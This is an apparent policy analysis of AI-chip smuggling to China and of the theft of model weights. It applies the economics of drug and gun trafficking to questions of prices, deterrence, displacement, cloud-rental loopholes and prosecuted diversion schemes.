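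In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) showed that the more inelastic demand is, the more it costs society to cut consumption further through enforcement. When demand is inelastic, the higher prices caused by enforcement raise total spending. In a competitive market that spending covers traffickers' costs, so more people and equipment go into evading the police. In an earlier version, *The Economic Theory of Illegal Goods* (2004), they concluded that if demand is inelastic, prohibition is worth enforcing only when the good does society net harm, not merely when it is worth less to society than to the buyer. They also showed that a tax on a legal good could cut consumption more than the best enforcement policy would, even if some producers went underground to avoid the tax.

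The 25% fee on H200 sales to China looks like that tax. Whether a tax or a ban is better for chips depends on the expected harm from a chip in Chinese hands. A server used to recommend videos probably does more good than harm, while one used to design weapons may not, and the seller often can't tell how the buyer will use it.

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity of demand for smuggled chips, but buyers have alternatives. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that some Chinese companies, unable to afford Nvidia's B300 servers, were looking at renting them for up to 190,000 yuan a month. The purchase price of 7 million yuan equalled about three years' rent at that rate. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that others were bidding for older Nvidia hardware and repurposing gaming cards. This suggests that commercial demand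 for the newest servers is fairly elastic, though a buyer with state backing may pay almost any price.

A company with $100 million could buy about 180 B300 servers at the American price of $550,000 each, but only 31 at $3.2 million, roughly what dealers in Shenzhen were asking in November 2026.

### Why smuggled chips cost so much

Smuggled chips have sold at very different mark-ups. Epoch AI lists a deal in which about 2,000 chips worth some $50 million at the manufacturer's price resold for $103 million, and another in which 4,800 chips worth $180 million resold for $230 million. Prices for the B300 server, which holds eight chips, show how the mark-up changed over a year. Rearranging the formula gives the share of shipments that a smuggler could lose and still break even, ignoring transport and pay for risk:

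| Goods | Legal price | Price in China | Mark-up | Break-even share seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips | $50 million | $103 million | 106% | 51% |
| 4,800 chips | $180 million | $230 million | 28% | 22% |
| B300 server, late 2025 | $500,000 | about $590,000 | 18% | 15% |
| B300 server, April 2026 | $550,000 | about $1 million | 82% | 45% |
| B300 server, November 2026 | about $550,000 | about $3.2 million | 480% | 83% |

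Pan and colleagues reported the prices for 2025 and April. By June the server's price had passed 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), compared with $400,000 in the United States, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The November figure is the midpoint of the $3 million to $3.4 million that vendors quoted to the Washington Post, according to Shalev's *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (2026). Two months earlier the price had been $2 million. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) calls the November price a five- to sixfold mark-up. These are asking prices from a few dealers, and buyers may have paid less.

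The mark-up on smuggled goods can come from risk or from scarcity. A risk premium compensates smugglers for a cost they bear, while a scarcity premium goes to whoever has stock when demand exceeds supply. Unlike a risk premium, a scarcity premium should attract new smugglers until it disappears.

Risk explains very little of the November price. Suppose a ring has five organisers and moves 10,000 chips a year. Each year, each organiser has a 10% chance of spending five years in prison, and would want $1 million for each of those years. The ring must then pay its organisers $2.5 million a year for risk, which is $250 a chip, or $2,000 for an eight-chip server. If customs officers also seize 5% of shipments, about the rate the Malaysian figures suggest or somewhat higher, the model gives a delivered price of about $580,000 a server. Even if they seized half of all shipments and the organisers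 wanted ten times as much for risk, the price would be about $1.1 million.

Prices of old hardware support the same conclusion. James reported that servers with the five-year-old A100 chip had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Many of these servers must have been in China for years, and reselling them there is legal. Their owners faced no new risk of American prosecution, so scarcity must account for most of the increase.

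But enforcement can cause scarcity too. Pan and colleagues' sources said that B300 prices rose sharply after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026 and grey-market supply dried up. Chinese demand for computing was also growing quickly, the H200 was held up in negotiations between the two governments, and James mentions a customs freeze. Mejía's complaint about drug studies applies here, since nobody can say what the price would have been without the prosecution. Comparing Chinese and American prices partly addresses this problem. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the American price rose by 10% and the Chinese price by 75%, so the cause was mostly specific to China.

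The November rule on rented computing power seems to have widened the gap between the chip markets inside and outside China. After BIS announced it, sellers offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, and rental prices in Asia dipped, according to *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). The chips became easier to get outside China while dealers inside were asking record prices. Most of the price increase in China probably came before the rule, though, since the price was already $2 million in September.

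A gap of more than $2.5 million per server gives smugglers a strong reason to find new routes. In the cocaine market, Caulkins and Reuter found that no price spike between 1981 and 2007 lasted more than a few quarters. But the B300's price in China has climbed for about a year, perhaps because chip smugglers have to get servers from a handful of companies that can refuse to sell. Stan reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If such refusals continue, the mark-up could last, and it would come more from them than from smugglers' fear of prison.

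### Certainty and severity of punishment

Someone who wilfully breaks American export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. In the example of the five organisers, raising the time served from five years to that maximum would increase pay for risk from $250 to $1,000 a chip, still a small fraction of the chip's price. In theory, raising the chance of prison from 10% to 40% would have the same effect.

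In practice, a higher chance of prison probably does more than a longer sentence. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Caulkins and Reuter attribute this partly to people giving too little weight to the distant future, so the fifteenth year of a sentence hardly affects a decision made today. Catching more smugglers also closes routes and exposes their suppliers, whereas a longer sentence changes nothing until someone is caught. Governments can impose penalties much more severe than prison, as the United States has with its military strikes on suspected drug boats, but these also change nothing until a smuggler is found.

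Catching smugglers more reliably takes money. BIS had $122 million in 2025 to enforce export controls on everything from machine tools to missile parts. The chips that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled into China that year were worth roughly $8.5 billion at the prices in the Super Micro case, about 70 times that budget. American drug enforcement in the late 2000s cost about 250 times BIS's enforcement budget. For 2026 the administration asked Congress for about $300 million for BIS as a whole, up from $191 million, and got about $235 million. Shalev also reports that the Commerce Department has moved export-control agents onto the commerce secretary's security detail, which would mean that some of the new money isn't paying for investigations.

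The risk of prison adds more per chip for small smugglers than for large ones. A student who carries six chips, faces a 5% chance of a year in prison and values that year at $1 million needs more than $8,000 a chip to make up for the risk. Stricter enforcement would therefore tend to drive out couriers first and leave the trade to large rings, which are easier to find because they need shell companies, warehouses and a steady supplier. BIS could also choose its targets by the harm they do. In another reply to Pollack and Reuter, Felbab-Brown argued that because police rarely manage to limit the supply of drugs, they should focus on the most dangerous traffickers to shape the market that remains. For chips, that would mean pursuing smugglers who supply military laboratories before those who supply game studios.

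### Model weights

Most terms in the formula are zero or close to it for stolen weights, because a thief pays nothing for the goods, almost nothing for transport, and nothing to replace an intercepted copy. The remaining costs are pay for risk and the one-time cost of breaking in. Hackers who work for a foreign government from their own country face little chance of arrest, so they need hardly any pay for risk.

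An employee of the developer who copied the model file could lose a well-paid career as well as go to prison. If that person wanted $10 million to do it, the premium would be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent training the model, and the buyer would pay it only once. A higher chance of detection would raise the employee's price and might make some employees refuse any offer, but even at $100 million, theft could cost less than training.

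## Displacement: what traffickers do when a route is closed

Smugglers who face more risk can charge more for it or change how they work to reduce it. Displacement happens when enforcement blocks an illicit trade's route, method, supplier or product and the trade moves to another. Deterrence happens when some traffickers or buyers give up and the trade shrinks. If police close a route that carried 100 tonnes a year and 70 of those tonnes move to other routes, displacement is 70%. The closure has cut the flow by 30 tonnes, before counting police seizures on the new routes.

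Adaptation is a broader term for any change traffickers make in response to enforcement. A smuggler who starts bribing the customs officer at the usual crossing has adapted, but the goods still take the same route.

| What changes | Example with drugs | Example with AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Cocaine boats leave the open sea for coastal waters | Servers go through a different Asian country |
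| Method | Aircraft replace speedboats | A Chinese company rents chips abroad instead of importing them |
| Supplier | Coca growing moves from Peru and Bolivia to Colombia | Buyers turn from Nvidia to Huawei |
| Product | Painkiller users switch to heroin | Buyers settle for older chips or gaming cards |

### Evidence from drug markets and ordinary crime

The area through which cocaine travels from South America to the United States grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017. Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, argue that interdiction caused this spread. Their agent-based model, NarcoLogic, simulates many separate decision-makers who follow simple rules. It covers Central America in 180 monthly steps ending in 2014.

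In the simulation, two competing trafficking organisations choose which local transporters to use, and each transporter buys cocaine from one neighbour and sells it to another. A route with fewer stops is more profitable because fewer people share the money, but its legs are longer, and patrols are more likely to catch a load on a long leg. A police force with limited resources patrols the legs where it expects to succeed. It seizes the whole of any load it catches, and the transporters at both ends of that leg raise their estimate of the risk. The organisations then decide whether to add or drop transporters.

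The simulated trade began with direct routes to the northern countries and spread south as seizures increased, much as the real trade did. Traffickers who entered a new area first sent large loads through one or a few places, which researchers call the balloon effect. After seizures there, they split the loads among many places, which is the cockroach effect. Each place then handled less cocaine, while the flow through the whole area held steady or grew. In seven of the eight areas the researchers checked, the simulated quantities were broadly consistent with a US government database of known shipments.

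A version without the two organisations did much worse, and in most areas it produced too little cocaine or produced it too late. This suggests a trade moves faster when someone can see the whole network. If so, large chip-smuggling rings should switch routes more easily than small dealers.

NarcoLogic can't show how much interdiction reduces the cocaine trade, because Magliocca and colleagues set the amount of cocaine entering the network from government estimates, and that amount rises throughout the simulation. The database also contains only shipments that agencies learned about, so part of the apparent spread may reflect where agencies were looking.

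*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) provides evidence that drug traffic moved. Police don't crack down at random, which is the problem Mejía saw in the price studies, so Dell compared towns with close mayoral elections. Mayors from Mexico's conservative National Action Party (PAN) tended to support the federal campaign against traffickers. Where a PAN candidate narrowly won or lost, chance largely decided who took office, and the towns PAN won were otherwise like the towns it lost.

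Towns that PAN narrowly won had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 inhabitants a year than towns it narrowly lost. Most of the dead were traffickers killed by other traffickers. Dell argues that a crackdown weakens the gang that controls a town, and rivals then try to take over the town. This would also explain why crackdowns can bring violence without raising drug prices, a puzzle Mejía raised, since gangs can fight over a weakened rival's territory even when prices are flat.

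Dell computed the cheapest routes for moving drugs along Mexico's roads to the American border, assuming that traffickers avoid towns with a narrowly elected PAN mayor. Towns vote at different times, so the predicted routes kept shifting. When a town gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18%, and the monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. Dell had not used seizures to predict the routes, so the rise in seizures is good evidence that traffic moved. Dell did not estimate the share of traffic diverted because she thought that would require untenable assumptions about cultivation and seizure rates.

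Users can also switch to another drug. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller whose slow-release tablets some people crushed to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a tablet that was hard to crush. In a 2019 article, the economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power looked for the month when the trends changed. They found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Those deaths rose most in areas where people already had easier access to heroin and painkillers. The economists concluded that the new tablet saved no lives overall, because an additional heroin death offset each painkiller death it prevented. Fentanyl can't have caused the change that began in 2010, because it spread through the heroin supply a few years later.

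Displacement is usually smaller for ordinary crime. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure didn't cover. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare these effects with the original reduction, the crime that moved was generally less than the crime prevented.

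Enforcement probably displaces smuggling more than burglary, because a smuggler who quits leaves buyers ready to pay someone else and a burglar does not. Dell similarly argues that displacement should be stronger where criminals can easily work somewhere else. Evaluators also tend to look for displaced crime nearby, so they can miss a smuggling route that moves across a continent.

### The American strikes on drug boats

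Since 2 September 2025, American forces have been destroying boats they suspect of carrying drugs. By July 2026 they had attacked at least 67 boats and killed at least 221 people, according to *67 boat strikes. 221 dead. The cocaine hasn’t slowed, officials report*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The toll for the first year was 227 (Turse, 2026, *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*). A strike on 30 November killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*), and the total had reached at least 248 by 6 December (Williams, 2026, *U.S. Caribbean Boat Strike Kills Two as Toll Nears 250*). Deaths have fallen from about 19 a month in the first year to about seven a month since.

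Legal analysts have called the strikes executions without trial. The military's Southern Command, which runs the operation, released no evidence of drugs aboard the boat it hit on 5 December.

Two months into the campaign, analysts at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) found that the strikes had disrupted smuggling routes and that cocaine prices and drug-related violence had risen. Prices later fell back to their previous level, and the analysts concluded that the strikes had not noticeably changed price or availability. Purity, which falls when dealers stretch a scarce supply, stayed high. A kilogram sold in Florida for $13,000 to $15,000, about half the price of five years earlier. President Trump has nonetheless said at least 15 times that the strikes cut maritime trafficking by 97% or 98%.

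Traffickers moved to larger vessels and kept close to the coast, where American forces are less likely to fire. They also used more aircraft, flying from hidden airstrips on the Colombian-Venezuelan border to Guyana and Suriname. A Colombian security official said that more cocaine was leaving through ports on large ships. On Colombia's La Guajira peninsula, the DEA analysts allege, traffickers use the same route as before but pay officials to learn where American ships are and launch their boats once the ships have gone.

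The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that traffickers have adapted for decades and that the strikes impose "systemic friction" on them. Changing routes costs traffickers something, but if that cost were large enough to matter, prices should have stayed high, and the price rise lasted only months. An Ecuadorian naval intelligence official said that the cartels can afford freight costs five or even ten times higher, and expect ten vessels to get through for each one destroyed. Losing one load in eleven raises the cost of a delivered kilogram by 10%, or about $1,300 on a Florida price of $14,000. General Francis Donovan, who oversees the operation, told senators in March that strikes were "probably not the most effective tool".

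Even if every trafficker had kept to the old routes, the strikes would have removed little cocaine. The largest load the Coast Guard's Miami Beach station has recently found on one boat weighed about 1.7 tonnes. If all 67 boats had carried that much, the strikes would have destroyed about 113 tonnes, under 3% of a year's world production. Any larger effect had to come from frightening crews away. Fear may have had some effect that doesn't show in the price data, because production was at a record high and prices might otherwise have fallen further.

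The strikes also hinder ordinary investigations. Agents rely on low-level informants to build cases against senior traffickers. According to a DEA official, these informants are now being kept out of the field so that American attacks don't kill them.

### The argument that closing a route is useless

The boat strikes fit a common argument against interdiction, which rests on four premises:

1. Traffickers have other routes, methods, suppliers or products.
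2. Switching to them costs little.
3. Buyers want as much as before.
4. Producers can supply as much as traffickers want to move.

If all four premises are true, the same quantity arrives some other way. Cocaine comes close to meeting them all. Traffickers found new routes within months, they can absorb much higher freight costs, and the area under coca tripled between 2014 and 2024. Chips meet some of the premises much better than others.

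Smugglers have had a choice of routes. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes several American prosecutions in which the goods went through Southeast Asia. In one case, the papers gave the destination as Malaysia or Singapore, where exports needed no licence at the time. Prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people over 130 B300 servers and say that 74 of the servers entered China.

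In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to its licence requirement. Singapore's government said it was studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Brazil is the only one of the five outside Southeast Asia, and BIS did not explain why it was included. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives the most likely reason as a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. If so, BIS may have been more worried about who would use the chips in Brazil than about smugglers taking them out.

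Smugglers can still send chips through countries that need no licence, such as Taiwan. BIS may have left Taiwan out because its factories make most of the chips and many of the servers, so a licence requirement would slow legal production. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. But BIS acts more slowly than smugglers, who can set up a new shell company in days. The suspicious gap in the Malaysian trade records dates from 2024 and 2025, and the licence requirement came in November 2026.

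The rule also exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States, if the exporter reports the sale. The exemption lets American cloud companies keep building in Malaysia, but it gives smugglers a reason to set up American front companies. Prosecutors in one Florida case allege that the front company was a local real estate firm that had never completed a property deal.

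Changing the route costs smugglers very little. At an air freight rate of $10 a kilogram, flying a 130-kilogram server costs $1,300, or about 0.2% of the US price of a B300 server. Tripling the distance would add about half a percentage point to that share. Smugglers would spend more on finding a seller who accepts the new buyer's story than on the extra freight.

### Renting chips abroad

Before the November rule, Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, which created TikTok, were training language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. The Shanghai company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security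 Act*.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated the most and the least that Chinese companies could have been renting. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what the leading American AI labs use leaves about 11 million. Further deductions leave about 9 million available to rent, which is the maximum. The minimum is about 670,000, the total of the deals known from press reports and company statements. King thought the true figure was probably close to this minimum. ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million.

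King's lower figure nearly equals 660,000, Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Legal rental may therefore have given Chinese companies as much computing power as smuggling did. Not all of this rental was displacement, because Chinese companies, like companies elsewhere, would have rented some computing power anyway.

Tencent's rental deal works out at $80,000 a chip. That is more than the roughly $69,000 a newer B300 costs in the United States as part of a server, though the rental price presumably includes electricity and staff. It is still far below the $400,000 a chip that Shenzhen dealers were asking for B300s in November. Renting has other drawbacks. Customers share the capacity and depend on someone else's schedule, according to a Tom's Hardware report on Chinese plans to rent Nvidia's Rubin chips.

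The shift from smuggling chips to renting them abroad made Chinese companies easier for American regulators to cut off, because BIS can pressure a provider in Malaysia to drop a customer but can't recover a chip from a Chinese data centre. Many of these companies had reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Their providers now need licences, which BIS will grant or refuse case by case.

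Some of this demand will move again. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 300 B200 chips, so replacing Tencent's 15,000 would take about 50 separate data centres, none with other large Chinese customers. Linking them to train one model would make them count as a single data centre. Splitting the chips up would work better for a company that only wants to run finished models for its users, since each site can hold its own copy of the model.

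The exemption for recommendation systems is another loophole. A company that runs both a video app and a language model could rent chips for the first and use them for the second, and the provider would have trouble detecting the switch.

Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, which would not involve exporting them. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May that closing only foreign rentals would push the companies there. The Remote Access Security Act, the House bill on cloud access, was before the Senate, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* from the news agency IANS (2026).

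The November rule could still have a large effect. Suppose it ends half of the 670,000 H100-equivalents of known rentals, and smugglers or other providers replace a quarter of the loss. Chinese companies would lose about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 2.8 million ChinaTalk estimates they can use in total. Both fractions are guesses, but the rule would achieve nothing only if the replacement rate approached 100%.

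### Demand and supply for chips

An OxyContin user who switched to heroin got a cheaper and more dangerous drug. Chinese companies that have turned to older servers and gaming cards are still buying chips, but they get less computing done for the same electricity. Growing Chinese demand for chips therefore supports the third premise less than it first seems to.

Prices are the best available test of whether smugglers can replace closed routes. The price of a B300 server in China climbed for about a year, to nearly six times the American price. If smugglers could replace every blocked route cheaply, it would have fallen back towards the American price, just as cocaine prices fell back within months of the first boat strikes. Growing demand and China's own import restrictions may account for part of the rise, but a mark-up that large and lasting means smugglers have not been able to replace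 what the controls block.

Chip smugglers probably change routes rather than suppliers because they depend on the few companies that sell advanced chips. Huawei is the main alternative, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Displacement to a Chinese supplier may happen eventually, but it will be much slower than a change of route.

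However, the world's total supply of chips hardly limits smugglers. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the 20 million sold worldwide, so a ring with a cooperative seller won't run out of chips. Closing one country to the ring does little, because the same seller can ship to another. But a seller who refuses suspicious orders cuts off every route that starts with them.

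### Model weights

Displacement is a much bigger problem for weights. A thief might break into the developer's network, bribe an employee, steal the file from a company that hosts the model, or train an imitation on answers from the model's public interface. Suppose bribery has a 20% chance of working, hacking has a 15% chance, and the thief can try only one. If the developer makes bribery impossible, the thief switches to hacking and the risk falls only to 15%. Making hacking impossible would leave the risk at 20%, because the thief would have chosen bribery anyway.

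When a route is closed, chip smugglers permanently lose the sales they would have made while looking for a new one. A thief who needs only one copy of a model's weights loses only time, and the delay matters if a better model comes out before a second attempt succeeds.

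## Diversion: how legally made goods reach forbidden buyers

Chip smugglers can't make advanced chips, so they have to get them from the companies that do, or from those companies' customers. In all the cases below, they diverted chips that had been sold legally. Cocaine traffickers don't need diversion, because illegal laboratories produce 4,100 tonnes of the drug. Drug companies probably make less than a tonne a year, for use in surgery, so stealing all of it would add almost nothing to the traffickers' supply.

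Guns are much more like chips. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) traces guns for American police. In 2021 it received requests to trace about 460,000 guns. About 19,000 of them were homemade, often from kits, and nearly all the rest came from a licensed factory or importer.

### Where guns leave legal hands

Investigators can usually use a gun's serial number to find the shop that first sold it and the person who bought it. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* drew on about 9,700 trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021. In about 40% of them, agents found a straw purchaser, someone with a clean record who buys a gun for a person who can't pass the background check or wants to stay out of the records. Private sellers who dealt in guns without a licence were about as common. The true share of straw purchases could be lower,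 because the form buyers have to sign at the shop may make these purchases easier to find than other methods.

*Following the Gun* (2000), an earlier ATF study, found that licensed dealers who broke the law appeared in fewer than one in ten investigations but accounted for nearly half of the trafficked guns. Thieves are another source. Americans reported more than a million guns stolen between 2017 and 2021, nearly all from private owners.

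Armies can lose weapons in bulk, as when Albania's government collapsed in 1997 and crowds took more than half a million weapons from army depots. Some of these later reached fighters in Kosovo. Poor records can hide smaller losses. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office found that the American military could not fully account for about 110,000 rifles and 80,000 pistols it had issued to Iraqi forces. Nobody could tell which of those weapons were still with the right soldiers, though some probably were.

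A government can also pass on weapons that it has promised to keep. Arms exporters usually ask for an end-user certificate, a signed statement that the buyer will use the goods itself and won't transfer them without permission. The best evidence on how these promises fail comes from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation. Its investigators photograph the markings on weapons near the front line and ask manufacturers and governments to identify the first buyer. Its *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) covered more than 40,000 items that Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces had recovered from the Islamic State since 2014.

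Islamic State had looted most of its weapons from the Iraqi and Syrian armies. But the United States and Saudi Arabia had also bought weapons from Eastern European countries and given them to Syrian opposition groups, in breach of the certificates, and some of these ended up with Islamic State. In the fastest case, Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the US Army in December 2015. Iraqi police recovered it from Islamic State in Ramadi 59 days later, so if the exporter had checked on it after a year, the check would have come ten months too late.

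The investigators could document only the weapons that soldiers recovered and let them see, so their figures don't measure the whole arsenal. Still, they had thousands of captured weapons to examine, whereas knowledge of chip diversion comes mainly from company records, intercepted messages and cooperating defendants.

### Front buyers in the United States

Barath Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides chip smuggling into initial purchase, evasion of customs controls, exit from a port, and transshipment through another country. It identifies 11 tactics across these stages and argues that smugglers are probably more successful than officials suspect, because they combine several tactics. In the American prosecutions, nearly every ring lied at more than one stage, which supports the point about combining tactics.

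One alleged scheme closely resembles a straw purchase at a gun shop. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that four people used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. One of the four owned an Alabama electronics company that supplied the chips. The group allegedly exported 400 A100 chips between October 2024 and January 2025 and received $3.89 million from China.

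Agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100 chips and one of 50 separate H200 chips. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's capacity, so the chips that got through equal about 130 H100s. If each supercomputer held eight chips, the stopped shipments had about as much computing power as the chips that got through.

In a larger Houston case, Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. More than $50 million of the money came from China.

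Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, with a related conspiracy. Neither had admitted the charges when the department announced the case. Gong's group allegedly bought chips through straw purchasers who claimed to have customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly recruited inspectors to check the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After agents detained some of the goods, he allegedly discussed false stories that might get them released.

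The government seized more than $50 million of chips in the operation, about 31% of the $160 million. The real share could be lower, because some of the seized goods may have belonged to Gong's network instead of Hsu's. But it is still far above the low single digits that Malaysian customs seizures suggest. The difference makes sense because agents who already know a ring's warehouses can wait for the goods, while a customs officer has to pick the right crate out of thousands.

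### Orders in another country's name

Other smugglers bought openly but lied about where the goods were going. On 29 September 2026, a grand jury indicted Greg Lui, owner of the reseller EarthMade Computer near Los Angeles, on charges of sending more than $300 million of restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. Shipping companies normally move other people's goods, so it is unusual for one to spend tens of millions of dollars on AI servers.

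One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million in total, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers containing 8,500 chips in all. The 27 servers went to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that a buyer in China had them. Lui has been under arrest since 1 October, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

In an earlier Los Angeles case, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with shipping chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracking chips by radio, notes that investigators in such cases reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records long afterwards. The chips did not transmit their location.

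A seller's compliance checks stopped another scheme before any servers moved. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly set up a group chat in 2023 to buy servers for China with forged papers from sham buyers in Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that English ordered 750 servers for $170 million that October, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence. The seller refused the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. When Kelly drafted a pitch that mentioned Chinese customers, Zheng allegedly told him to delete every reference to China. Prosecutors charged all three in March 2026.

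If both orders had gone through, the three men would have moved more servers than EarthMade allegedly did. Outsiders rarely learn how many such orders sellers turn down.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, in the largest case, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the Californian server maker Super Micro and sat on its board. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed the company's Taiwan office, and a broker named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to The Washington Times (2026), it put Liaw and Chang on leave, stopped working with Sun and said the alleged conduct broke its rules.

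The allegations begin with a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the scheme worked as follows:

1. Liaw and Chang had Company-1 order servers from Super Micro, supposedly for itself.
2. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents so that Super Micro would approve the orders.
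3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1.
4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors trace about a fifth of these, worth $510 million, to China, though news reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. The traced servers all went between late April and mid-May 2025, and prosecutors allege that many more also went to China. At the Super Micro prices behind Epoch AI's estimates, $510 million would buy some 29,000 H100-equivalents, over 200 times what the Florida ring delivered.

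Two or three large cargo planes could carry $510 million worth of servers. At EarthMade's price per server, that sum buys about 1,800 machines, which together weigh 235 tonnes.

Company-1's growth in purchases was easier to notice than the cargo. It bought $99.7 million of goods from Super Micro in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, making it the company's 11th-largest customer, according to Fortune (2026). To reach $2.5 billion in total purchases by the end of 2025, it had to buy at about sixteen times that rate over the next year and a half.

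The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real machines, to deceive Super Micro's auditors. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a warehouse, although prosecutors say the real ones had already left for China. EconoTimes reports that one of the auditors was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

Prosecutors say that Sun and others set up some of the same dummies that December for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded them loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving the stickers onto the dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

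Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts of conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The obstruction count was not among the March charges and probably concerns the staged inspection. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

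The Washington Times suggested that the case could become harder to prosecute because the government allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026. But such sales still require licences, and smugglers never applied for them. Some of the servers also contained B200 chips, which exceed the new limit for case-by-case review.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in Epoch AI's database, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia located only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 are 37% of the total, and more than the 29,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors quantified in the Super Micro case.

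The missing 50,000 chips were not necessarily smuggled. Some may have been in storage or awaiting installation, and Megaspeed may have resold others within Southeast Asia. Import records can also count a server twice if it crosses a border twice. Megaspeed could have served Chinese customers lawfully by renting them chips, though some customers, particularly those with military ties, may have wanted the machines themselves.

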